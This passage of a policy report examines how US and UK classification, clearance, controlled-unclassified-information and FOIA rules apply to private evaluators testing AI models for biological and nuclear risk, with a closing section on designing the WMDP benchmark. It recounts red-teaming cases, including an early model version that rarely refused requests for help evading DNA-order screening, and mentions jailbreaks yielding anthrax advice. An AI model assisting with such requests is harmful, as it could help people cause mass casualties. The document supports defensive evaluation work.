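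Agencies prefer to award classified work to companies that are already cleared, but a company generally needs classified work to get cleared. A subcontract from a large defence contractor is often the easiest way for a small organisation to start.

An evaluator also can't use one classified contract to have its whole staff investigated. The regulation requires contractors to request only the clearances they need and forbids them to build a pool of cleared employees for future work.

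Some companies hold facility clearances that cover access only at other sites. Their employees read and write classified material at a government building or another contractor's office, so the company doesn't need a vault. This arrangement would suit an evaluator with two or three cleared specialists. Storing classified material in its own office would require approved containers, and processing it there would require accredited computers, which are expensive to run.

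DCSA then reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. The company completes a form that asks about foreign shareholders, non-citizens on its board, debts and contracts with foreign parties, and foreign income. It must disclose any single foreign source that provides 5% or more of its revenue, and total foreign income of 10% or more. A company that answers "yes" to a question can still qualify, but DCSA may demand measures such as a board resolution or, in serious cases, a separate board of cleared Americans who control the classified work.

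Evaluators are more exposed to concerns about foreign influence than their size suggests, because many depend on a few large donors and some work for foreign governments. SecureBio would probably have to report its share of the European Commission contract if it made up enough of its income. DCSA is unlikely to be very concerned about money from a European public body, but it might be concerned about an anonymous overseas donor.

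### What the government can classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most classification. It sets four conditions:

- an official with classification authority makes the decision
- the US government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced
- the information belongs to one of eight listed categories
- the official can identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause

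Biological evaluations could easily fit the categories of information eligible for classification, which include weapons of mass destruction, intelligence activities, and scientific matters related to national security, and the possible damage from disclosure is not hard to describe. But a transcript that a nonprofit produced for a developer normally fails the second condition, however dangerous it is, because the information must be owned by, produced by or for, or controlled by the government. Officials therefore cannot classify the transcript, though they can ask the nonprofit to keep it private, and export rules may restrict who sees it.

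The law treats nuclear weapons information differently. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" to include all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except data the government has declassified. The definition applies no matter who produced the data, so the government regards even a physicist's private calculation as secret from the moment it is written. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that drew on public sources and interviews. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows the law to reach that far.

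Congress has never passed a law that makes biological information secret from the moment it is created, as it did for nuclear weapons, and such a law would be much harder to write. Nuclear weapons research began in a secret government programme, whereas universities, hospitals and drug companies produce most knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and doctors need it. If every method for growing a lethal virus were automatically secret, vaccine researchers would be breaking the law. The closest equivalent is a patent law that lets the government order an inventor to keep an application secret. It can apply to private biological inventions, but evaluators seldom seek patents on a model's answers.

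### When a private finding becomes classifiable

A private evaluator that works with the government can lose control of its findings. Under the industrial security regulation, the government can classify information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract only if the information incorporates classified information the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

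| What the evaluator does | Can the government classify the finding? |
|---|---|
| Tests a model for its developer, using open sources | No |
| Voluntarily sends that report to an agency | The agency can classify its own analysis, but not the evaluator's original unless it acquires an interest in it |
| Runs tests under a government contract | Yes, if the results meet the other conditions; the contract's security instructions should define what is classified |
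| Uses classified threat data to choose questions or interpret answers | Yes, if the finding would reveal something classified |

Suppose a private test shows that a model gives excellent advice on drying a particular bacterium, and an intelligence agency knows that a terrorist group has tried to dry it and failed. The model's score may already be public, but a report that connects the two facts would reveal what the agency knows about the group and could be classified Secret. The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. This rule applies only if the government owns or controls the compilation, so officials could not use it to classify a nonprofit's private archive.

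Federal contractors, grantees and licensees that produce something they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. An evaluator with a federal grant for unclassified work could therefore have to withhold a surprising result from its own foreign staff for a month. An evaluator with no federal contract, grant or licence has no such duty, even if it finds the same thing.

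The harder problem is controlling what cleared employees remember. An employee who has read that an enemy programme struggled with one step may later write a question about that step for an unclassified test, and may not remember whether the idea came from a journal or a briefing. Evaluators that do both classified and unclassified work would be wise to have uncleared staff write the public test sets, or to let the agency check questions written by anyone it has briefed.

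### The nuclear tests of Claude

The best-documented classified evaluation of a commercial model concerns nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. NNSA later switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

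NNSA's experts could compare the model's answers with weapons knowledge that Anthropic was not allowed to have. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of the models, then wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons questions from ordinary ones about energy or medicine. To share the list with Anthropic, NNSA prepared it at a classification level that the company's staff could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically.

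Testing the classifier was also difficult because NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic would not share users' conversations, so they used artificial prompts. NNSA supplied examples, Anthropic generated hundreds more and ran them through the classifier, and NNSA checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

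Those figures imply that about three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful (if *p* is the harmful share, 1 − 0.052*p* = 0.962, so *p* ≈ 0.73). Nearly all real conversations are harmless, so the test is a poor guide to how often false alarms occur in real use. Anthropic found some when news from the Middle East led users to ask about nuclear weapons. It reports that a second system, which reviewed flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

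A similar arrangement might work in biology. Cleared officials could test a model against secret threat data and give a private evaluator a list of unclassified topics that deserve more attention. The evaluator would need no clearance and could keep its foreign experts. However, it would have to trust the list without seeing the data behind it, and a list vague enough to be unclassified might omit the details needed to write useful questions.

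### Testing through the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests a wider range of models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Earlier agreements covered Anthropic and OpenAI. By May 2026 CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

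Developers often supply versions of their models with fewer safeguards, as they do for SecureBio. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* describes a further advantage that private evaluators lack: a taskforce through which specialists from across the government can take part and comment. In a classified environment, those specialists can ask the model questions that would themselves reveal secrets. The prompts, answers and logs would all have to stay on accredited systems, so the specialists could not use the developer's ordinary servers.

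CAISI changed its name in the autumn to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has also worked with a private company, Scale AI, with no sign that the company needed a clearance. In October Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale kept the data out of circulation so that models could not learn the answers. Private firms can therefore help the government test for dangerous knowledge without classification, at least if they do not need threat intelligence to write the questions.

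### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

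Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any release to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get early access. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. It allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they could brief an outside evaluator but would not have to.

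Keeping a cyber benchmark secret makes it harder to train on. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy also stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that even a developer's staff may not learn the results if they lack clearances, and that the executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold.

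The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models by the start of August and kept the text confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the review productive, but outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers found.

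### Does anything similar cover biology?

From public information, the classified evaluations do not appear to cover biological risk. The order's benchmarks cover only cyber capability, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the August framework in the same terms. Because the framework's text is secret, outsiders cannot rule out a biological annex.

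In October 2024 President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, ordered a roadmap for classified evaluations of whether advanced models could create or worsen deliberate biological threats. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), the roadmap had to include the scope and priority of the tests and safeguards to prevent anyone from mistaking them for an offensive weapons programme. That risk is serious because a secret government project to test how well AI can plan a biological attack would look bad to other members of the Biological Weapons Convention. The memorandum also gave the Energy Department 270 days to set up a pilot project on chemical and biological testing, according to The Decoder.

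Both deadlines fell in 2025, after the change of administration, and the agencies do not seem to have published a roadmap. In June 2026 President Trump replaced the memorandum with NSPM-11, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NSPM-11 mainly concerns the government's own use of AI, but it also directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this work could include joint testing and information sharing. NSPM-11 also creates a reserve of experts from outside government, which might conceivably allow a few private biologists to join such work.

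CAISSI could run classified biological tests under its agreements with developers, and may already do so. The voluntary accord of 29 September covers biology more explicitly than those agreements do. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists biosecurity and chemical threats among the areas in which the six signatories promised internal controls. These are company controls with outside review rather than a government benchmark.

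The government still discusses testing methods in public. On 24 November the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent body, invited public comments on a draft guide, as announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Private evaluators can respond without a clearance until 22 February.

### What cleared testers would gain

Access to threat intelligence is the strongest reason for an evaluator to seek clearances. Private threat models are partly guesswork because an evaluator can ask experts which step of making a weapon is hardest, but rarely knows which steps real groups have attempted, where they failed, or which materials they could obtain. If an agency knows that several groups could grow a bacterium but not spread it, an AI model that helps with growing it is less alarming than one that helps with spreading it. An evaluator without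 this knowledge may weight the two equally.

The benefit of a clearance depends on how much useful intelligence the government has. Biological attacks are rare, and the government's information about foreign programmes may be old or sparse. A cleared evaluator could spend a year gaining access and find that the briefings add little to the published literature.

Criminal law also protects classified information better than private secrets. Someone who steals an unclassified answer key may face charges for hacking or stealing trade secrets, but an employee who leaks one may face only a lawsuit for breach of contract. Under the Espionage Act, a person entrusted with national defence information who gives it to someone not entitled to receive it can go to prison for up to ten years. Classified material is exempt from freedom of information requests, so an agency that receives an evaluator's classified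 findings would not have to release them.

A clearance would also improve vetting, because government investigators can search records that a commercial screening company cannot. But the government does not share the investigation file with the employer, and because malicious insiders are rare, most of the people flagged would still be false alarms. The process also depends heavily on someone reading the applicant's answers, as Bruce Ivins's clearance shows.

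### What clearance would cost

The first drawback of classifying a test is the loss of expertise. Export rules allow a British specialist to see much of the biological material in a test, and a South African specialist can sometimes see it under a licence. A classified test would usually exclude both, along with American permanent residents. It would also exclude citizens who refuse the intrusive investigation or do not want to work for defence agencies. Because the field has so few specialists, a cleared team might understand the threat better but have less expertise in virology.

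The time needed to get a clearance is an equally serious problem. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its latest test of an OpenAI model, which was unclassified, began when it received access on 26 October, and it delivered preliminary findings four days later. An early version, tested with OpenAI's external filters turned off, had rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks on DNA orders. OpenAI supplied a new version, which refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November. If the finding had been classified, OpenAI's engineers would have needed clearances to read the description of the fault. An evaluator that applied for clearance when it received access would still have been completing the paperwork when the model was released.

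Clearance also weakens an evaluator's control over what it publishes. A contractor needs the agency's approval to publish any information about a classified contract, even if the information is unclassified. Staff who see certain intelligence also sign agreements to submit later writing on related subjects for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits of a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, because he had not submitted it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Evaluators have demanded full editorial control from developers, but a clearance could require them to give some of that control to an agency.

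Classified results are difficult for outsiders to check. When SecureBio publishes a score, other specialists can question its method and a rival evaluator can try to reproduce the result. If a classified test finds a model safe, the public has to trust the testers. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely tell when officials break that rule.

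Results can also go unpublished without formal secrecy, as has happened at CAISSI. Hickok cites reports from June that the administration had asked the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian account of Associated Press reporting, described a centre that had stopped publishing research, had no permanent director and had a budget of only $10 million a year. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics fear political interference, while others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. While the centre publishes nothing, private evaluators are among the few sources of public results, so the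 public loses more when an agreement restricts what they can publish.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a federal system containing sensitive details about models would attract attackers. A government network should be better defended than a nonprofit's, but it would also hold information about the weaknesses of every participating developer in one place.

For most evaluators, these burdens seem too great to justify clearing the whole organisation. It would be better to clear two or three staff, who would work at a government site and help officials interpret model behaviour while their colleagues test models and publish as before. The cleared staff would still face prepublication review, and the evaluator would need a rule about which projects those staff could work on afterwards.

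### Using federally funded research centres

In October 2026 Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed a different compromise in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. She objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director both helps to set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. Universities, nonprofits or companies run these centres under long-term agreements with a government sponsor.

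Liu's candidates include the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and centres run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings, cleared technical staff and Defense Department contracts, so they could start much sooner than a new evaluator. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do when the government uses outside assessors to check cloud computing services.

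The proposal deals well with financial dependence on developers but less well with dependence on the government, because a centre that depends on Defense Department contracts may hesitate to tell the department that its benchmark is poor. The assessors' findings would presumably also stay classified, so the public would learn only that a second organisation had reviewed the benchmark.

Liu wrote about cyber capability and her candidates are strong in computing, so a biological version would need other centres. Federally funded research centres with cleared biologists include the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center in Maryland, which studies biological threats for the Department of Homeland Security. RAND, which has examined how AI agents use biological tools, runs several federally funded centres alongside its private research.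 It may be the closest existing model for an organisation that does both classified and public evaluations.

A small evaluator could not easily become a research centre, which needs a government sponsor and usually a lot of money. It could instead work for one as a subcontractor, perhaps writing unclassified questions that the centre's cleared staff select from and score. The evaluator would keep ownership of its questions if the contract said so, but it might never learn which ones the government found useful.

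### Vetting and secrecy in Britain

Britain also requires a sponsor, so neither individuals nor companies can apply for themselves. The main levels are:

| Level | Typical access | What the check adds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Routine government work | Identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions |
| Counter-Terrorist Check | Sensitive sites or people at risk from terrorism | Security Service (MI5) records |
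| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET material | Credit and financial history |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | A detailed interview, referees and a closer look at finances |

The baseline standard is technically a pre-employment check rather than a clearance, and an evaluator can carry out most of it without government help. A company that will hold SECRET material on its own premises needs a facility security clearance, which also requires a government sponsor.

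Nationality matters less in Britain than in the United States. Some posts are reserved for British citizens, but a foreigner can hold Security Check (SC) or Developed Vetting (DV) clearance. Officials normally expect about five years' residence in Britain for SC and ten for DV, because they need a history to check. A South African virologist who had lived in London for six years could therefore be cleared for a British SECRET test. In the United States, the same virologist would need a rare exception, even after six years in Boston. Britain also aims to process clearances faster than the United States does in practice, in around 25 working days for SC and 95 for DV, although the vetting service has often missed these targets.

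Private evaluators may find sponsors more easily as the government expands its work on biology. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab aims partly to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to government contractors as well as officials, and an evaluator working for a British minister's department would normally count as a contractor. Its staff could commit an offence by making a damaging disclosure about defence or international relations, or by disclosing information likely to lead to a crime, if they obtained the information through the contract. Such information could include a model's instructions for growing a pathogen, and it does not have to be marked SECRET. The maximum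 sentence is two years, and the Act has no public interest defence.

A purely private evaluator mostly falls outside that Act, but the National Security Act 2023 may protect its files. Under section 1, a person can get a life sentence for obtaining or disclosing "protected information" for a foreign power, if they know or ought to know that their purpose harms the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. This covers any information to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be, to protect those interests, whether or not the government owns it. A London nonprofit that restricts access to an answer key because it could help someone make a weapon would have a good argument that the key qualifies, even without a contract, a clearance or a classified stamp. The offence requires acting for a foreign power, so it would not apply to an employee who carelessly posted the key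 online.

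## Controlled unclassified information rules and when they apply

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified US government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Reading it does not require a security clearance, so a private evaluator is more likely to handle CUI than classified documents. Most of an evaluator's own test material is not CUI, however dangerous it is, because the evaluator made it for itself or for a developer rather than for the government.

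### How the system works

Agencies used to protect sensitive unclassified information under more than 100 markings, according to the Department of Commerce's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Guidelines* (2019). One was "For Official Use Only". The Center for Effective Government complained in *Administration Identifies Unclassified Information to be Safeguarded* that agencies used such labels to create "pseudo-secrecy" with little oversight. In November 2010, President Obama signed Executive Order 13556 to replace the markings with a single system. The National Archives runs that system and issued its detailed rules in *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016).

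Those rules are now 32 CFR Part 2002, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016). An agency may use the label only for information that fits a category in a public registry, and every category must be based on a law, regulation or government-wide policy. An agency's general power to assess risks and make decisions does not count, so officials alarmed by a model's advice on growing a virus cannot call it CUI for that reason alone. GSA (2024), which manages much of the government's purchasing, tells its staff that even a new category must have a legal authority stating that the information deserves protection.

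CUI Basic is the default, with one standard set of protections. Information is CUI Specified if the underlying law sets out its own handling rules, which may be stricter than the standard ones or simply different. Export-controlled information can be either, depending on which legal authority applies.

A CUI document carries a banner reading "CUI" or "CONTROLLED", and its first page identifies the agency responsible. For Specified information, the banner also gives the category, such as "CUI//SP-EXPT" for export-controlled material. Where feasible, the agency adds a date or event after which the protection ends. Information that qualifies is CUI even if nobody marked it, and the holder still has to protect it.

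People who hold CUI may share it with anyone who has a "lawful government purpose", which includes any activity the government authorises or recognises as within its legal authority. A virologist who writes questions for an agency's contractor would normally qualify, but a merely curious friend at another evaluator would not. The agency can narrow the audience by adding an approved restriction, such as one that excludes foreigners. Without such a restriction, the CUI rules do not stop the British and South African members of the Boston team from receiving the information, although export rules might. An evaluator that wants a tighter restriction on the agency's information must ask the agency to apply it.

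The CUI rules bind private organisations only through contracts, grants and other agreements, which must require recipients to follow the rules and report any failure to do so. If an agency has to share information without an agreement, it can only tell recipients that the government strongly encourages them to protect it. An evaluator that receives a CUI document after an informal meeting may therefore have no enforceable duty under these rules to protect it.

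Agencies are supposed to remove the label, or "decontrol" the information, as soon as practicable once it no longer needs protection. A holder can also ask an agency to do this. A leak does not remove the label, so if a CUI test set appeared on a public website, the evaluator would still have to protect its own copy. Removing the label also does not authorise anyone to publish the information.

### Which categories could cover an evaluation

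No category in the National Archives' *CUI Registry* names AI model findings or pathogen sequences. The registry's change log shows no new entries after September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The categories titled "Genetic Information" and "DNA" are less relevant than they sound. According to the National Archives' *CUI Category* descriptions, the first covers individuals' genetic tests and family medical history, and the second covers human material used for law enforcement. The National Archives lists a category for chemical-terrorism vulnerabilities and several for nuclear information, but no biological equivalent. An agency that wanted to protect evaluation material would have to use a more general category.

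| Category | What it covers | Evaluation material it might include |
|---|---|---|
| Export Controlled | Information whose export could harm national security or nonproliferation, including dual-use technology | A workable, unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen |
| Export Controlled Research | Research that falls under a particular section of the Commerce Department's export rules | Unpublished results from a laboratory study |
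| Controlled Technical Information | Technical information with a military or space application | Data sets and reports from a military biodefence project |
| General Proprietary Business Information | Trade secrets, product research and performance specifications | A developer's details of an unreleased model |
| Information Systems Vulnerability Information | Information that could lead to harm to computer systems | A technique for getting past a model's filters |
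| General Critical Infrastructure Information | Systems and assets vital to security, the economy or public health | A weakness in the checks on DNA orders |

The Export Controlled category fits hazardous biology best, because the Department of Defense's *Export Controlled* page explicitly includes dual-use items and anything identified in the two main sets of export regulations. But it covers an answer key only to the extent that export law does, so it would probably exclude many troubleshooting questions. The Controlled Technical Information category is narrower still, because the information must have a military or space use and the National Archives excludes anything that is lawfully public without restrictions.

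The proprietary category protects a developer's business, so it would cover a harmless detail about training data as readily as a dangerous capability. It is doubtful that the categories for system vulnerabilities and critical infrastructure would apply. The laws that the National Archives cites for system vulnerabilities concern federal information security, but a jailbreak that produces advice on anthrax endangers people, not a government network. Calling a DNA company's screening software critical infrastructure would also be hard to justify, though an agency might try if the software's weakness were serious enough.

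In its December 2024 *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged the body that later became CAISI to help prevent the release of "highly sensitive biological data" while preserving access for legitimate research. A new CUI category could serve that aim for data the government holds, but it would first require a new law, regulation or policy.

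### One test set in three situations

The definition of CUI excludes information that a private organisation keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from an agency or was created or held for one. If the Boston team writes 300 questions about rescuing failed virus cultures, with expert answers, and keeps them in its own systems, they are not CUI unless the team wrote or holds them for an agency.

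If a foundation or a developer pays for the work, the set is not CUI. The National Academies note, about biological data in general, that whoever holds privately funded data is responsible for its security. If the team voluntarily sends a copy to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, that copy becomes government-held information, but the original on the team's own computers remains private. The centre's copy could be CUI if it fits a category, perhaps as proprietary business information.

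If a federal agency commissions the same questions under a contract, the team is creating them for the government. Those questions become CUI if they also fit a CUI category. An unpublished method for producing Nipah virus probably would, but a question on basic sterile technique would not, even in the same file. The contract should specify which parts are CUI so the team does not have to guess. A grant is less clear because the evaluator may be doing its own research with public money, and much depends on the grant's terms.

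In the third case, the team has its private set, and an agency gives it an unpublished table of culture failures marked as CUI. The team uses the table to write 20 more questions. The rules treat restating or paraphrasing CUI as re-using it, so a question that conveys the table's contents needs protection even if it copies none of the wording. The original 300 questions are still private, but a document that combines both groups needs a CUI banner. The team would be wise to keep the new questions in a separate file, or it may later have trouble showing which questions it can freely share.

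Using the 20 questions may be harder than storing them. To test a developer's model on them, the team has to send them to the developer, which needs a lawful government purpose for receiving them and servers with suitable security. For defence contracts, an outside cloud service that holds CUI generally has to meet the government's FedRAMP Moderate standard or an equivalent, and a developer's ordinary test server for an unreleased model may not meet it.

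### What a small nonprofit has to do

Holders of CUI have some simple duties. They must keep CUI in a place with controlled access, prevent outsiders from seeing it or overhearing discussions of it, and destroy it so that nobody can recover it. They must also check that printers and scanners do not keep copies.

The rules for computer systems are more demanding. Agencies must use the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security standard, Special Publication 800-171, when they set requirements for CUI Basic on a private organisation's systems. The CUI regulation still cites the 2015 edition, but NIST has revised the standard several times. Revision 2, from 2020, has 110 requirements in 14 families, including access control, staff training, incident response and physical protection. Revision 3, from 2024, has 97 requirements in 17 families. NIST merged or dropped some older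 requirements and added families on planning, buying systems and services, and supply chains. Many of the new requirements have several parts, so the lower total does not make the standard easier to meet.

Under either version, an evaluator must give people only the access their work requires and use multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a hardware key. Its logs must let it trace actions to individual users, which is difficult if several testers share one API key. It must have a plan for handling security incidents and test it. It must also screen people before giving them access to systems that hold CUI, but NIST does not specify how, so the modest checks available to a private employer may be enough.

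The requirements apply to the systems that handle CUI and those that protect them, so an evaluator can limit the work by keeping CUI on a small separate network. If an evaluator runs a system on an agency's behalf, such as an archive of the agency's own test data, the law treats it as a federal information system, and the agency can demand the stricter security it uses internally.

Defence contractors also have to prove that they comply. The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification has three levels. UC Santa Cruz's *Controlled Technical Information (CTI)* explains that Level 2 is meant to protect CUI and uses the NIST 800-171 controls. These come from Revision 2, even though Revision 3 is newer. Depending on the contract, the organisation either assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor every three years, and a senior official confirms each year that it still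 complies. The department began requiring self-assessments in new contracts on 10 November 2025 and was scheduled to start using outside assessors more widely a year later. Contractors must also report cyber incidents that affect defence CUI within 72 hours.

When the department issued the scheme's rules in 2024, it estimated that over three years a small organisation would spend about $37,000 on Level 2 self-assessment, or about $105,000 if it used an outside assessor. Neither figure includes the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because the department assumed that contractors with CUI already met them.

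In January 2025 the government proposed a common set of CUI clauses for contracts across all agencies. A standard form would list the CUI involved in each contract, and the contractor would have to follow Revision 2 and report a suspected incident within eight hours. The government estimated that a small business would spend about $176,000 on compliance in the first year and about $104,000 in each later year. For a nonprofit with 20 employees, the recurring cost could roughly equal one specialist's salary, which is hard to justify for a single small contract. The clauses were still a proposal at the end of 2025, so an evaluator negotiating with a civilian agency should check the security terms in the contract itself.

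### Labels that are missing or wrong

Contractors often struggle to tell what is CUI, and the law firm McCarter & English (2024) says that existing guidance has contributed to the confusion. The University of Texas at El Paso (UTEP) tells its researchers that agencies are responsible for identifying and marking CUI, but that the lead researcher must ask if the agency provides no guidance. An evaluator in doubt may treat everything as CUI, which avoids a breach but makes ordinary collaboration slower and more expensive.

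Agencies can also apply the label too widely. Under the regulation, it is misuse to mark information that does not qualify, and agencies may not use the label to hide illegality or incompetence or to avoid embarrassment. Holders who think a label is wrong can challenge it, anonymously if they prefer, and the agency may not retaliate. A dispute can go to the National Archives and eventually to the President.

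These safeguards are better than those the old markings offered, but they are slow. The agency must give the challenger an expected timetable, but the regulation sets no deadline for a decision, and the evaluator has to follow the label in the meantime. If a model test lasts five days, a successful challenge may come too late to help. The agency and the evaluator would do better to agree on a written list of what is CUI before the work begins.

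### Freedom of information requests

A CUI label does not by itself stop the public from obtaining an evaluator's test set through the Freedom of Information Act. The regulation requires agencies to decide each request on the document's content and the Act's exemptions, whether or not the document is marked as CUI.

No Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exemption covers dangerous information in general. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use the exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps and data about stored explosives, despite its concern for public safety. Congress has exempted some records about laboratories registered for select agents, but that does not help an evaluator whose work consists of questions and transcripts. The exemption for classified information does not apply to CUI.

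The exemption for confidential commercial information is more promising. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that it applies at least where the owner customarily keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. A company that sells evaluations should be able to meet that standard, but a nonprofit that gives its test set away to approved researchers may have more trouble showing that the set is commercial. If an evaluator marks a submission as confidential business information, the agency should normally notify the evaluator and let it object before releasing the document.

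The safest option is for the agency not to take a copy. The Freedom of Information Act covers agency records, so a requester generally cannot use it to obtain files that exist only on a private evaluator's computers. Officials could inspect the questions at the evaluator's office and take away only the scores. This makes the government's conclusions harder for others to check, so it is best suited to the answers that would help a weapon maker most.

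### Universities and the NIH alternative

Universities face several of these regimes at once. The Association of American Universities' *Current Security Control Regimes* lists CUI alongside classification and export controls, and counts more than 120 CUI categories in 20 groups. Universities can reasonably object that rules designed for contractors fit badly with open laboratories, visiting researchers and students. The usual solution is to keep CUI on a separate system with few users, so that the rules don't affect the rest of the campus. This limits the disruption, but the university still has to pay for the system, and a small department may have only one project that needs it.

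The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires similar computer security without relying on the CUI label. Researchers who want controlled-access human genomic data from its repositories must sign a data use agreement. For requests and renewals since 25 January 2025, they must also attest that the systems holding the data meet NIST 800-171, or an equivalent international standard if they work abroad. NIH does not require outside certification, which makes access cheaper but means that a careless institution's assurance could go unchecked.

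The National Academies describe two ways of deciding who gets access to NIH data. For dbGaP, a database that links genes to traits and diseases, committees of federal employees review every request, including repeat requests from the same scientist. All of Us, a large health research programme, relies more on the user's credentials. The user's institution signs a contract, and the user takes training, passes an exam and accepts a code of conduct. Researchers analyse the data on the programme's own platform and may not remove individual records or models trained on them.

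The All of Us method would suit evaluators that have only a few days to run a test, because they could be approved before the developer provides a model. The method's requirement that users publish a description of every study would need to change, because a description of a biological evaluation could reveal to attackers which weakness the evaluator was looking for.

NIH designed its genomic policies mainly to protect the privacy of the people whose genetic data it holds, not to prevent misuse of viral or bacterial data. It could attach similar security terms to unpublished pathogen data, including the kinds that the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would restrict. Those terms would bind only people who obtained the data from NIH, so they would not cover a table that a private evaluator compiled itself.

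## Keeping hazardous test sets secure while using them

The rules on controlled unclassified information seldom apply to private test sets, so evaluators mostly have to decide for themselves how to protect them. The easiest protection is to write questions that would do little harm if they leaked. Past a certain point, making the questions less harmful makes the test worse, so evaluators also restrict who gets a copy and try to control what happens to the questions after a model processes them.

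### Making the questions less dangerous

The best-known early attempt is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of developing it at more than $200,000. The questions cover knowledge close to the most dangerous material but leave out that material itself. Some concern a precursor, such as published research on enhanced pathogens, which overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop a new virus. Others fall near the edge of a sensitive topic, or cover one component of a weapon without the rest.

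The team based many of the biology questions on published papers. An attacker gains little from a question whose answer is already published. But the model may have been trained on the same papers, so a good score can reflect recall more than problem-solving ability.

Experts then flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it at once. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those fields for sensitive information. This is a sensible minimum, because one specialist may not notice that a routine step in their own field is where outsiders get stuck. Two specialists with similar training could still miss the same problem, and neither may notice that several individually harmless questions together provide useful information.

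Removing sensitive items also removes the questions an evaluator most wants answered. Li and colleagues kept 122 deleted biology questions as a private set, which let them check how much this mattered. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team retrained them to remove hazardous knowledge. This is decent evidence that the public questions were a fair substitute in 2024. But both models were fairly weak even then, and similar averages could hide a large difference on the few questions that matter most. Li and colleagues also caution that a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one that passes may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

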